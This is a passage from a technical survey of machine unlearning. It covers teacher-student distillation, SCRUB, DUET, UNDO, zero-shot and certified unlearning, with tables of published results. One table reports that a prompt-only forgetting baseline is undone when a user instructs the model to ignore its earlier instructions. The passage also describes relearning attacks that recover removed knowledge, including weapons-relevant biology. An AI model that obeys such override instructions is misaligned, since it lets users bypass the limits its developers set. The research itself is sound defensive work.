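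The same paper warns of this danger, calling it the "Streisand effect" after the singer whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. In its example, a model has to forget pictures of Boeing aircraft. The model should still recognise most of them as aeroplanes, because it has seen other aeroplanes. If it confidently calls every Boeing an animal or a mushroom, it must still be able to recognise Boeings to get them so consistently wrong. Chundawat and colleagues apply this reasoning to accuracy but not to their attack scores. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification* (2024) does apply it to attack scores, and concludes that the best score is very close to the retrained model's.

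Unlearning with an incompetent teacher can make forgotten images easier to identify. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues trained an attacker to distinguish forgotten images from images the model had never seen, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They removed 100 images of one class from a small network trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker was right 71% of the time before unlearning and 78% after unlearning with an incompetent teacher.

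An attacker with access to the model before and after a deletion can also compare the two versions. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) showed that this often reveals more than an ordinary membership attack, especially for models that generalise well. Even exact retraining changes the outputs, but a drop in score from 0.98 to 0.00 is easier to notice than a drop to 0.52.

### Measuring forgetting without a retrained model

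Since developers normally have no retrained model to compare with, Chundawat and colleagues proposed the zero retrain forgetting (ZRF) score, which compares the unlearned model M with the incompetent teacher on the forget set:

ZRF = 1 − average of JS( M(x), I(x) ) over the forget set

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. A ZRF of 1 means the model responds to the forget set exactly as the random network does. For the cat example above, the score rises from 0.79 to 0.99.

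Chundawat and colleagues explain that an unlearned model should be about as random on the forget set as a retrained model would be, and that a ZRF score near 1 is undesirable. Their results overshoot this target. On rockets, the original model scores 0.87, the retrained model 0.93 and the unlearned model 0.99, so the unlearned model is as far above the target as the original was below it. On babies, the scores are 0.84, 0.87 and 0.98, so the unlearned model is much further from the target than the original was. ZRF also favours this method because it measures closeness to the same random network that the student learned to copy.

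The right ZRF score depends on the data and the network, and the developer doesn't know it without a retrained model. Chundawat and colleagues suggest using the model's ZRF on a test set as the target, since the model has never seen those examples. *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure whose ideal value is always zero. For each class, it compares the unlearned model's average output on the forget set with the original model's average output on unseen examples. In the paper's tests, this measure had a correlation of 0.92 with a direct comparison against the retrained model. The developer needs unseen examples that resemble the forget set, though these can be artificial.

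### How much of the retain set the method needs

In another experiment, Chundawat and colleagues trained a network to recognise six activities from the smartphone sensor data of 30 people. They then tried to make it forget one person, varying how much of the retain set they used. The last column gives the JS divergence between the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models; lower values mean the outputs are closer.

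| Share of retain set | Epochs | Accuracy on forget set | ZRF | Divergence from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 1 | 98.3% | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 1 | 94.5% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 2 | 94.0% | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 5 | 91.1% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Retrained model | – | 99.1% | 0.72 | – |

With 10% of the retain set and one epoch, the network still classified all of the person's data correctly, as it had before unlearning. Accuracy is almost useless for measuring forgetting here, because the retrained model got 99.1% right without ever seeing that person. People's movements are similar enough that training on the other 29 was sufficient. The ZRF is more informative. At 0.62, it is closer to the original model's 0.58 than to the retrained model's 0.72, which suggests that the network had forgotten little.

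Using more of the retain set or training for longer made the outputs on the forget set more random. A larger sample may have this effect because it means more training steps per epoch. Chundawat and colleagues prefer using 30% of the retain set for two epochs, which matches the retrained model's ZRF exactly. But accuracy is then five points too low, and the outputs are further from the retrained model's than those of the barely changed network in the first row. Two models can be equally random on average and still respond differently to individual examples.

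### SCRUB: moving away from the original model

Kurmanji and colleagues do without the incompetent teacher. In their method, SCRUB (scalable remembering and unlearning unbound), the original model is the only teacher. The student starts as a copy of it and then moves away from its outputs on the forget set while staying close to them on the retain set. Training minimises:

α · KL( C(x) ‖ S(x) ) averaged over the retain set
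\+ γ · the ordinary training loss on the retain set
− KL( C(x) ‖ S(x) ) averaged over the forget set

The constants α and γ set how much weight the retain set gets. The minus sign in the last line makes training increase the divergence on the forget set. Optimizing all the terms at once made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates between one epoch on the forget set and one on the retain set. It can finish with extra epochs on the retain set to repair any damage.

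Training a student to move away from the original model doesn't give it a definite target, as copying an incompetent teacher does, so the student can keep moving until its answers on the forget set are conspicuously wrong. This is acceptable if the developer wants to remove a bias or correct mislabelled data, but for privacy it leads to the Streisand effect. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a step called rewinding. The developer saves the student after every epoch and sets aside unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. At the end of training, the developer measures the student's error on these unseen examples and returns to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that value.

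In a test that removed 100 images from ResNet-18, the attacker was right 65% of the time against the original model, 78% after SCRUB without rewinding, and 59% after SCRUB with rewinding. The figure for the retrained model was 54%.

SCRUB needs more data than the incompetent teacher. It trains on the whole labeled retain set for several epochs, and rewinding also requires unseen examples. In the ResNet-18 experiment, SCRUB went through the 39,900 images in the retain set five times, for a total of about 200,000 training examples. One epoch on 30% of the same set would use about 12,000.

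This saving may not be available in practice. When Kurmanji and colleagues tested the incompetent teacher with 30% of the retain set, the error on test data was high, so they gave it the whole set. They still found that it forgot poorly and made the model worse. In one test, they mislabelled 50 images in each of two classes, trained a network on them, and then tried to make it forget these 100 images. The incompetent teacher reduced the number of test images that the network confused between the two classes from 92 to 27, not far from the retrained model's 18. But the network still gave a wrong label of any kind to 47% of the test images from these classes, compared with 24% for the retrained model. With SCRUB, the figures were 20 images and 19%. SCRUB is Kurmanji and colleagues' own method, however, and they had to write their own version of the competing incompetent teacher because no code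 was available at the time.

Spartalis and colleagues later tested both methods and one of their own. The table shows their results for removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from ResNet-18.

| Measure | Retrained model | Incompetent teacher | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on forget set | 91% | 71% | 100% |
| Accuracy on retain set | 99% | 71% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test set | 91% | 66% | 93% |
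| Membership attack | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.94 |

The incompetent teacher damaged the whole model, while SCRUB appears to have forgotten very little. Spartalis and colleagues trained for ten epochs, whereas Chundawat and colleagues trained for one, which may explain part of the damage. The incompetent teacher's results also varied widely between runs. With a vision transformer, however, its accuracies were all within three points of the retrained model's. The method's success therefore depends heavily on the network and the settings, and a developer without a retrained model for comparison would find it hard to tell whether the method had worked or had damaged the model.

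In *RULER* (2026), the incompetent-teacher method passed tests based on the model's outputs, but the network's internal representations still contained significant traces of the forget set. The attack in *Source-Free Class Relearning* could also restore classes that this method had removed.

### Teachers for language models

The same loss can be applied to each token a language model predicts. Savelli, Munis and colleagues (2025), in *MALTO at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tried this on a model with one billion weights in a competition on removing sensitive text from language models. Their best incompetent teacher produced random predictions. This version scored 0.406 overall, the highest of the methods they compared, and 0.984 out of 1 for resistance to membership attacks.

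It also made the model forget what it was supposed to keep. The model's score for reproducing the retain set fell from 0.991 to 0.000. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 26.5% to 23.4%, but it had started close to the 25% expected from guessing. A method could therefore score well overall in the competition even if it made the model forget almost everything.

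Random predictions are a poor target for a language model, because a model that had never read about a person would still answer questions about them in normal sentences, perhaps saying that it did not know. Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, get this behaviour by prompting the original model to respond as if it had never known about, for example, the Harry Potter books. This prompted model is the teacher. The student sees the same questions without the prompt and learns to match the teacher's scores for the 1,000 most likely next tokens.

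This method needs very little data. To make a model forget Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions totaling 1,319 tokens, plus 914 tokens of unrelated questions to protect the rest of the model. The books have about 1.44 million tokens. The developer needs only questions about the books, not the text of the books or the correct answers.

| Measure | Original model | Model with prompt (the teacher) | DUET |
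|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter answers, 100 questions | 32.13 | 2.18 | 4.27 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 84.29 | 80.09 | 78.33 |
| MMLU | 61.46 | 61.46 | 61.45 |
| Harry Potter answers, 500 questions | 39.99 | 4.52 | 5.98 |
| The same 500, after an instruction to ignore earlier instructions | 40.59 | 37.62 | 7.27 |

The answer scores measure overlap with the correct answers, so a low score on Harry Potter indicates successful forgetting. The prompt alone works well until a user overrides it, while DUET's forgetting survives such an override because it is in the weights. DUET also reduced a different model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make weapons, from 63.7% to 29.4%, which is close to guessing. The unrelated questions were still necessary, because MMLU fell to 55.17 without them.

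DUET stops a model from answering questions on a topic, wherever the model learned about it, which is a different problem from the one erasure requests create. Zhong and colleagues do not compare the result with a model trained without the books. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost knowledge or only refuses to reveal it.

### Starting from the old weights

DUET, SCRUB and the incompetent-teacher method all start the student from the original weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this matters. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. The second model was an ideal teacher for forgetting Korean because it had never learned the language. They then trained two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights,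 until their outputs almost matched the teacher's.

The students behaved almost identically until Lee and colleagues trained them on Korean. The student with the old weights relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only teacher. The same happened with multiplication and division. Copying even a perfect teacher had not removed the knowledge from the old weights. Someone who can only query a model might never notice the difference, but anyone who can download and retrain it could recover what it was meant to forget.

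The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is to unlearn first and then distil the result into a fresh network. The order is important, since a student can learn about missing data from a teacher that still knows it, as the experiment with the digit 3 showed. Because training a new network is expensive, they also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs). The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, partly overwrites the resulting weights with random noise, and repairs the damage by distillation from the unlearned model:

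θ′ = (1 − α) θ + α β N

Here θ stands for the weights after ordinary unlearning, N for random weights and β for the strength of the noise. The constant α sets how much of the old network to destroy. A higher α makes relearning harder but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

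The repair needs far more data than that, although it can be unlabelled. In the experiments with small models, Lee and colleagues distilled on up to a full epoch of the original training data. To remove dangerous knowledge from a model with two billion weights, they used UNDO with only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training data. Relearning became harder, but MMLU scores fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. Lee and colleagues think too little distillation caused the weaker result. A developer that no longer has the original data would need a substitute, such as artificially generated examples.

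## Substitutes for the missing training data

A developer without the retain set can still make a model forget, for example by random relabelling, but protecting everything else the model has learned is harder. To do this, researchers have tried artificial examples, methods that change the model only near the forget set, and estimates of how changing the weights would affect the loss on the retain set. The table shows what each approach requires besides the trained model.

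| Approach | Requirements | What it can forget |
|---|---|---|
| Generating images from the model | Names of the classes to forget | Whole classes |
| Altering forget-set examples to stand in for other classes | Forget set | Whole classes, in the tests so far |
| Smoothing the model around each forget-set example | Forget set | Classes, parts of classes or single examples |
| Estimating curvature from the forget set | Forget set | Any examples, but only in linear or linearised models |
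| Using a surrogate dataset | Forget set, similar data from elsewhere, size of the original dataset | Any examples, with a guarantee only for linear or linearised models |

Papers on these methods often use the term "zero-shot unlearning". In some papers it means that the developer has only the model, and in others that the developer also has the forget set.

### Generating images from the model

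*Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "zero-shot unlearning" in its stricter sense, where the algorithm receives the model's weights and the names of the classes to forget, but no training examples. The examples could be missing because the developer had only temporary access to the dataset, or because a public dataset has since disappeared. Both of the paper's methods use the model itself to produce training images.

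The simpler method starts from random pixels and adjusts them while the model's weights stay fixed. For each class to keep, the developer adjusts an image until the model confidently gives it that class's label. For the class to forget, the developer adjusts an image to make the model's error for that label as large as possible. The developer then trains the model on both kinds of image. If the class to forget is the digit 7, the high-error images pair the label "7" with patterns unrelated to sevens, while the low-error images help the model keep recognizing the other digits.

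An image that a model confidently labels as a 5 may look nothing like a real 5, so these images may protect the other classes poorly. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) used the method to remove the rocket class from networks trained on CIFAR-100. With VGG-11, an older type of image network, accuracy on the other classes fell from 66% to 27%, and the network still recognised 24% of the rockets. A vision transformer kept most of its accuracy on the other classes but still recognised 94% of the rockets.

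Chundawat and colleagues' second method, **gated knowledge transfer**, is a form of distillation. The original model is the teacher, and the student starts from random weights. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Training repeats these steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of images.
2. A gate discards every image that the teacher gives more than a very small probability of belonging to the forgotten class. The limit is 0.01 for datasets with ten classes.
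3. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs on the remaining images.
4. The generator learns to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree, because these show what the student has yet to learn.

The limit has to be this strict because a student can learn about a class from images of other classes, as in Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the digit 3. *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a looser gate that blocked only images the teacher classified as the forgotten class. With AllCNN, a small convolutional network, the student still recognised 90% of the forgotten class's images in SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and 66% in CIFAR-10.

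The method can forget classes but not single examples, because the gate checks the classifier's output for a class, such as "7", and the classifier has no separate output for one particular photograph of a 7. The developer also cannot tell which of the generated images reflect that photograph. The method could therefore remove a person from a face-recognition model in which each person is a class, but not one patient from a model whose classes are diseases.

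Zhang and colleagues found that the generator increasingly produces images that the gate discards. The student never learns the forgotten class, so its predictions for that class always disagree with the teacher's, and the generator produces more and more images of it. If the teacher gives an image a 90% probability of being a 7 and the student gives it 0.1%, that class alone adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.1, to the disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues made a network forget the 7s in SVHN, 45% of the generated images were 7s, compared with 10% without a gate. The gate discarded 78% of all generated images, so the student had little to learn from.

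They made two changes. The first, inhibited synthesis, reverses the sign of the forgotten classes' contribution, so that the generator now tries to maximise:

Σ Tₖ ln(Tₖ/Sₖ) over the retained classes − Σ Tₖ ln(Tₖ/Sₖ) over the forgotten classes

Tₖ and Sₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to class k. Producing a 7 now counts against the generator.

The second change, post-filtering, keeps every image but edits the teacher's raw scores, which the network later converts into probabilities. It lowers the forgotten class's score to the lowest of any class and divides the difference equally among the other classes. Suppose the teacher scores an image 6 for "7", 4 for "1", 2 for "9" and 0 for "4". Lowering the score for "7" to 0 takes away six points, so the other three scores rise by two each, to 6, 4 and 2. The student can still learn that the image looks more like a 1 than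 a 9, but not that it is a 7.

The table gives accuracy on the retained classes. Accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero for the first three models. The last column gives the results when Zhang and colleagues used generated images to copy the whole original model, without making it forget anything.

| Dataset and network | Retrained model | Gated transfer | With both changes | Full copy, no forgetting |
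|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 94.1% | 55.2% | 92.7% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 91.4% | 57.6% | 86.0% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4% | 58.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100, one class, ResNet-18 | 70.4% | 59.7% | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes, ResNet-18 | 70.1% | 49.9% | 62.6% | 61.8% |

With both changes, the student does about as well as the full copy. Its remaining gap to the retrained model therefore comes mostly from the quality of the generated images, and a better gate would not close it.

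Zhang and colleagues also measured how quickly each student could relearn the forgotten class. The AllCNN students took about as long as a retrained model, but the ResNet-18 students took 45% of that time on SVHN and 28% on CIFAR-10. Some information about the class may therefore have reached the ResNet-18 students through the generated images, even though they started from random weights.

Gated transfer can also fail completely. In Foster and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, it left a vision transformer with 1% accuracy on the retained classes and VGG-11 with 2%, about the same as guessing. Zhang and colleagues got 60% on the same dataset, but they used a different network and trained the generator differently. Researchers have also applied zero-shot unlearning to federated learning, for instance in *Jellyfish* (2026).

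### Altering the forget set to stand in for other classes

A developer that still has the forget set can use it to produce substitutes for the other classes. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, do this with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a model to misclassify them. Their method is called ZS-PAG:

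1. The developer alters each forget-set image slightly until the model assigns it to the class that was originally its second choice. A 7 that the model now labels as a 1 stands in for real 1s.
2. The developer runs these proxies through the network and finds the main directions in which the inputs to each layer vary.
3. The developer gives the forget-set images new labels, chosen to reduce the estimated loss on the proxies. A penalty keeps the new labels from matching the true ones.
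4. The developer trains the model on the relabelled images, but removes from each update any part that lies along the directions found in step 2.

The last step protects the other classes because a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights. Suppose a layer computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂, and a₂ is zero for every image from the retained classes. Changing w₂ then has no effect on those images, so the developer can use it freely for forgetting. In a real network, the update for each layer is:

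w ← w − ηP∇ℓ, where P = I − SSᵀ

Here η is the step size, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the relabelled images, and the columns of S are the directions to protect. Multiplying by P removes the part of the gradient that lies along those directions.

On SVHN, randomly relabelling the forget set without protecting any directions reduced accuracy on the retained classes from 95.5% to 80.4%. Protecting the directions found from the proxies kept it at 95.0%, while protecting randomly chosen directions reduced it to 59.1%. The proxies therefore contain useful information about the missing classes.

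Chen and colleagues also ran the incompetent-teacher method with and without the retain set. They removed two people from the face dataset, one class each from SVHN and CIFAR-10, and ten classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones.

| Method | Faces, ResNet | SVHN, VGG | CIFAR-10, vision transformer | CIFAR-100, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
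| Retrained model | 96.3% / 0% | 95.6% / 0% | 86.6% / 0% | 75.4% / 0% |
| Incompetent teacher, with retain set | 87.5% / 6.4% | 96.0% / 3.3% | 85.5% / 2.2% | 71.9% / 8.3% |
| Incompetent teacher, without it | 74.6% / 5.8% | 78.2% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 4.2% | 24.7% / 8.7% |
| Gated transfer | 73.1% / 1.0% | 94.3% / 3.0% | 74.7% / 9.8% | 63.5% / 6.0% |
| ZS-PAG | 96.5% / 1.9% | 95.6% / 0.2% | 85.5% / 1.4% | 75.5% / 2.0% |

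The incompetent teacher method forgets about equally well with or without the retain set, but without it the model becomes far less accurate on the remaining classes. When Chen and colleagues removed three SVHN classes instead of one, accuracy on the others was 93.0% with the retain set and 18.5% without it. ZS-PAG reached 96.6%, slightly above the retrained model's 95.9%.

These results are the closest to retraining of any method in this group, but Chen and colleagues tested only whole classes. Step 4 protects every class except the one to forget. If the forget set contained scattered examples from all the classes, the protected directions would include the ones the model uses for those examples, so the method could do little to change its answers. A whole class also supplies hundreds or thousands of images to turn into proxies, whereas a request from one person might supply only a few.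 The paper's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the loss on the retain set stays about the same, but it does not cover how completely the model forgets.

### Smoothing the model around each forgotten example

The smoothing method of Foster and colleagues, called JiT (just in time), uses no stand-ins for the retain set. If a model has memorised an unusual example, its output may change sharply when the example changes slightly. If it could have inferred the right answer from similar examples, its output should hardly change. The developer therefore adds random noise to each forget-set example and trains the model to respond similarly to the original and the noisy copies. The loss for an example x is:

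ℓ(x) = average of ‖f(x) − f(x + ξⱼ)‖ / ‖ξⱼ‖ over N noisy copies

The model's output is f, and ξⱼ is the noise in copy j. Foster and colleagues give the example of forgetting one of a million photographs of black cats in a dataset. Suppose the probability of "cat" is 0.95 for the photograph and 0.94 for a noisy copy. The loss is then close to zero and the model barely changes, as it should, because retraining without that photograph would barely change it either. For an unusual photograph, the probability might drop from 0.95 to 0.55 with noise added. Training then brings the two outputs closer together, which tends to move the boundary between the classes towards the photograph and make the model less certain about it.

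The loss needs no labels and treats each example separately, so the method can handle any kind of request. It goes through the forget set only once and was the fastest of the zero-shot methods Foster and colleagues tested. The table again gives test accuracy on the retained classes, followed by accuracy on the forget set.

| What to forget | Network | Retrained model | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
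| Rockets, as a class of CIFAR-100 | VGG | 63.2% / 0% | 66.2% / 14.2% |
| Rockets, as a class of CIFAR-100 | Vision transformer | 90.1% / 0% | 87.5% / 51.9% |
| One person in a face dataset | VGG | 100% / 0% | 91.4% / 1.9% |
| Rockets, as part of a larger class | VGG | 72.9% / 11.5% | 73.7% / 19.3% |
| Rockets, as part of a larger class | Vision transformer | 94.6% / 22.3% | 92.2% / 0% |
| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | VGG | 87.7% / 91.0% | 86.3% / 88.7% |
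| 100 random CIFAR-10 images | Vision transformer | 98.6% / 98.8% | 98.0% / 98.0% |

Smoothing does little harm to the retained classes in most of these tests, but how much the model forgets varies widely. After smoothing, the vision transformer still recognised half of the rockets when they were a separate class. When they were part of a larger class, it recognised none, whereas a retrained model would have recognised 22%.

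As with the smartphone data in the previous section, accuracy is almost no help in judging whether the random images have been forgotten, but Foster and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack. With VGG, the attack labelled 70% of the images as training data before unlearning, 64% after smoothing and 79% for the retrained model, which had never seen them. With the vision transformer, the figures were 91%, 79% and 92%. Smoothing moved the score further from the retrained model's for both models. The method can accept requests to forget single examples, but these tests provide little evidence that it forgets them correctly.

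The method is also sensitive to its settings. Foster and colleagues ran 250 trials for each type of request to choose the learning rate and the amount of noise, and the best learning rates ranged from 0.0003 for VGG to 1.5 for the vision transformer. A developer without retained data would struggle with this search because they could not measure the damage to the other classes. Foster and colleagues warn that, without a formal guarantee, organisations could wrongly believe they had removed someone's data.

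### Estimating the curvature of the missing loss

Formal guarantees are easier to obtain for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. With the usual loss functions, the loss is then convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl. Training on all the data ends at the bottom, at weights w*. Without the forget set, the bottom would be somewhere else, and a single calculation called a Newton step can estimate where:

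w′ = w* + Hᵣ⁻¹ ∇f

∇f is the gradient (slope) of the loss on the forget set at w*. Hᵣ is the Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the loss on the retain set, and it describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

Suppose the model has a single weight θ, each example is a number x with a loss of ½(θ − x)², and the examples are 4, 10 and 1. The total loss is lowest at their mean, 5. To forget the 10, the developer needs the slope of its loss at 5, which is 5 − 10 = −5. The two retained examples each have a curvature of 1, so Hᵣ is 2. The new weight is 5 − 5/2 = 2.5, which is the mean of 4 and 1 and the weight retraining would give. The step is exact whenever the loss is quadratic, as it is here.

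The only part of this calculation that needs the retain set is Hᵣ. Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, estimate it from the forget set. They change the weights by many small random amounts v. Each change would alter the loss on the retain set by approximately:

ΔLᵣ ≈ −∇f · v + ½ vᵀHᵣv

The first term has a minus sign because the slopes of the two losses cancel where the total loss is lowest. If the developer could measure ΔLᵣ for enough changes, it could work out Hᵣ. Since it can't, Ahmed and colleagues use the change in the loss on the forget set, ΔLf, instead. They argue that both are close to zero for small changes and therefore close to each other. They then find the matrix without negative curvature that best fits all the equations.

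If the two loss changes never differ by more than g, the error in the estimated Hessian Ĥᵣ is at most:

‖Ĥᵣ − Hᵣ‖ ≤ 2g√d / (d + 2)

Here d is the number of weights. From this, Ahmed and colleagues derive a limit on the slope of the retain-set loss at the new weights, which would be zero for the retrained model:

‖∇Lᵣ(w′)‖ ≤ 4γC²n_f²(n − n_f) / [λ(n − n_f) − 2g/(d + 2)]²

Of the n training examples, n_f are in the forget set. C limits the slope of any example's loss, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The bound loosens as the forget set grows and tightens as λ increases. Both bounds are useful only if g is small.

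The one-weight example shows how the assumption can fail. The retain-set and forget-set losses have equal and opposite slopes, so small changes to the weight normally move them in opposite directions. Raising the weight from 5 to 5.1 increases the retain-set loss by 0.51 but reduces the forget-set loss by 0.495. Both changes are small, but they differ by about 1, while the curvature term that the developer wants to measure is only 0.01. Using the forget-set loss in the equation therefore gives a curvature of −199 instead of 2. Lowering the weight to 4.9 gives 201.

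Fitting both equations together cancels the errors in the two directions and gives a curvature of 1, which is the curvature of the forget set rather than the retain set. Using this value, the Newton step moves the weight to 0 instead of 2.5. The same cancellation happens in models with many weights if the loss is quadratic and the random changes are equally likely in every direction. In this example the two curvatures differ only because the retain set has twice as many examples, which rescaling would correct. But if the forget set is one class, or one unusual person's data, its examples may also have a different curvature from the retained ones. That difference can't be measured from the forget set alone, which is one of the limits on forget-only unlearning that the next section covers.

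Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by choosing the forget set at random, so that it resembled the retain set. They trained linear classifiers on features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on the retain set, then on the forget set.

| Dataset | Share forgotten | Retrained model | Estimated Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 74% / 73% | 74% / 73% |
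| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 74% / 72% | 71% / 68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 75% / 73% | 60% / 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 61.4% / 56.2% | 59.6% / 49.2% |
| Photographs of dog breeds (Stanford Dogs) | 10% | 67.8% / 60.2% | 68.3% / 54.5% |
| Photographs of objects (Caltech-256) | 10% | 61.1% / 54.8% | 57.9% / 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the results were good for small forget sets but deteriorated quickly as the forget set grew from 10% to 15% of the data. With 10% of the data to forget, accuracy on the retain set rose from 58% after 250 random weight changes to 71% after 500 and 74% after 1,000. This rise would be expected if errors in opposite directions cancel more completely as the number of changes grows.

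The method did much better than others that use only the forget set. In the same test with 10% of CIFAR-10, smoothing reduced accuracy on the retain set to 53%, and random relabelling reduced it to 22%. But that test involved forgetting 5,000 images, whereas Foster and colleagues had tested smoothing on 100 random ones. The method left the model useful, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report the original model's accuracy on the forget set, so readers cannot tell how much the model's treatment of the forgotten images changed.

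### Adding noise to match a surrogate dataset

Instead of estimating the curvature from the forget set, a developer can measure it on similar data from elsewhere. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use such a surrogate dataset and add random noise to the weights to hide the remaining error. They estimate the Hessian of the retain set as:

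Ĥᵣ = (n Hₛ − n_f Hf) / (n − n_f)

Hₛ and Hf are the average per-example Hessians on the surrogate dataset and the forget set. The formula uses the surrogate in place of the full original dataset and then subtracts the forget set's share. The Newton step is the same as before, except that it uses averages instead of sums.

The aim is **certified unlearning**, which guarantees that the result is almost indistinguishable from retraining. For any set of possible models, the probability that unlearning produces one of them must satisfy:

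Pr(unlearned) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained) + δ

The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped, and the retrained model also gets noise. Smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. If Δ is the greatest possible distance between the weights after the Newton step and the retrained weights, the noise needs a standard deviation of:

σ = (Δ/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this is about 4.8 times Δ. When the surrogate dataset is as large as the original, Basaran and colleagues' formula for Δ becomes:

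Δ = 2γLn_f² / (α³n²) + ‖∇f‖ · 2βn_f n · TV / (αn − βn_f)²

The first term covers the error that the Newton step would make even with the real data, and the second covers the error from using the surrogate. The loss must have a slope of at most L and curvature between α and β, and γ limits how quickly the curvature changes. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two datasets come from identical distributions and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. A less similar surrogate therefore requires more noise, which can make the model less accurate.

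The developer cannot calculate TV without the original data, so Basaran and colleagues estimate it by training a second model on the surrogate dataset and comparing its predictions with the original model's. They also use the original model to generate inputs that resemble its training data, and compare these with the surrogate dataset. If the estimate is too low, the developer adds too little noise and the guarantee no longer holds. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge this and that they tuned α, β, γ and L for each experiment, so the certificates in their experiments may be only approximate.

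The table gives their results for linear classifiers after forgetting a random tenth of the data, in the same format as before. For the first three datasets, it shows the test in which the surrogate differed most from the original.

| Dataset | Retrained model | With surrogate data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% / 76.0% | 77.7% / 75.8% |
| Stanford Dogs | 87.3% / 75.2% | 85.2% / 73.1% |
| Caltech-256 | 88.8% / 72.2% | 88.4% / 74.6% |

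The surrogates in these tests were easier to use than those many developers would find in practice. Basaran and colleagues split each dataset into two parts with different class proportions and used one as the surrogate for the other. A more realistic test used two separate collections of handwritten digits, MNIST and USPS, each as the surrogate for the other. In one direction, the unlearned model's accuracy was 94.9% on the retain set and 90.9% on the forget set, compared with 95.1% and 92.9% for the retrained model.

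Basaran and colleagues' guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Ahmed and colleagues' limit on the final slope assumes a linear classifier with a convex loss. Ordinary neural networks do not meet these conditions. To use their methods on networks, both groups start from a network trained on other data and replace part or all of it with a linear approximation, which makes the loss convex. In Ahmed and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, such a network had 93.5% accuracy on the retain set and 86.7% on the forget set after unlearning 15% of the data, compared with 93.6% and 87.7% after retraining. After unlearning a whole CIFAR-10 class with surrogate data, a linearised network still classified 5.1% of that class correctly and had 93.5% accuracy on the retain set.

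Even then, the guarantee covers only what the model learned after the linearisation. If the original network had already trained on the forget set, that data would still influence the original weights. A developer therefore has to choose this design before training on any data it might later need to remove.

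## What cannot be done with only the model and the data to forget

Several methods in the previous section use only the trained model and the forget set. This is called **forget-only unlearning**, and it cannot always match retraining. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) proves that for several common learning algorithms, the model and the forget set do not contain enough information to work out the retrained model. A better unlearning algorithm would not help, because training has already discarded the missing information.

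### Why one answer cannot fit two datasets

The argument has four steps:

1. Two different datasets can produce the same trained model.
2. Deleting the same examples from both can require very different retrained models.
3. A forget-only algorithm receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it must give the same output. If it uses randomness, its outputs must follow the same probability distribution.
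4. That output cannot be close to both retrained models, so the algorithm fails on at least one of the datasets.

Suppose a learner classifies blood test results as positive or negative. It returns the lowest result labelled positive and uses it as the threshold.

| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | 10, 20 | 10, 20 |
| Positive examples | 30, 40, 90 | 30, 80, 90 |
| Trained threshold | 30 | 30 |
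| Threshold after retraining without the 30 | 40 | 80 |

If the person whose result is 30 asks to be forgotten, the algorithm receives a threshold of 30 and the example 30, whichever dataset the developer used. The right answer is 40 for A and 80 for B. An answer of 60 is off by 20 for both, and no single answer has a smaller worst-case error. Choosing at random between 40 and 80 gives the right answer only half the time.

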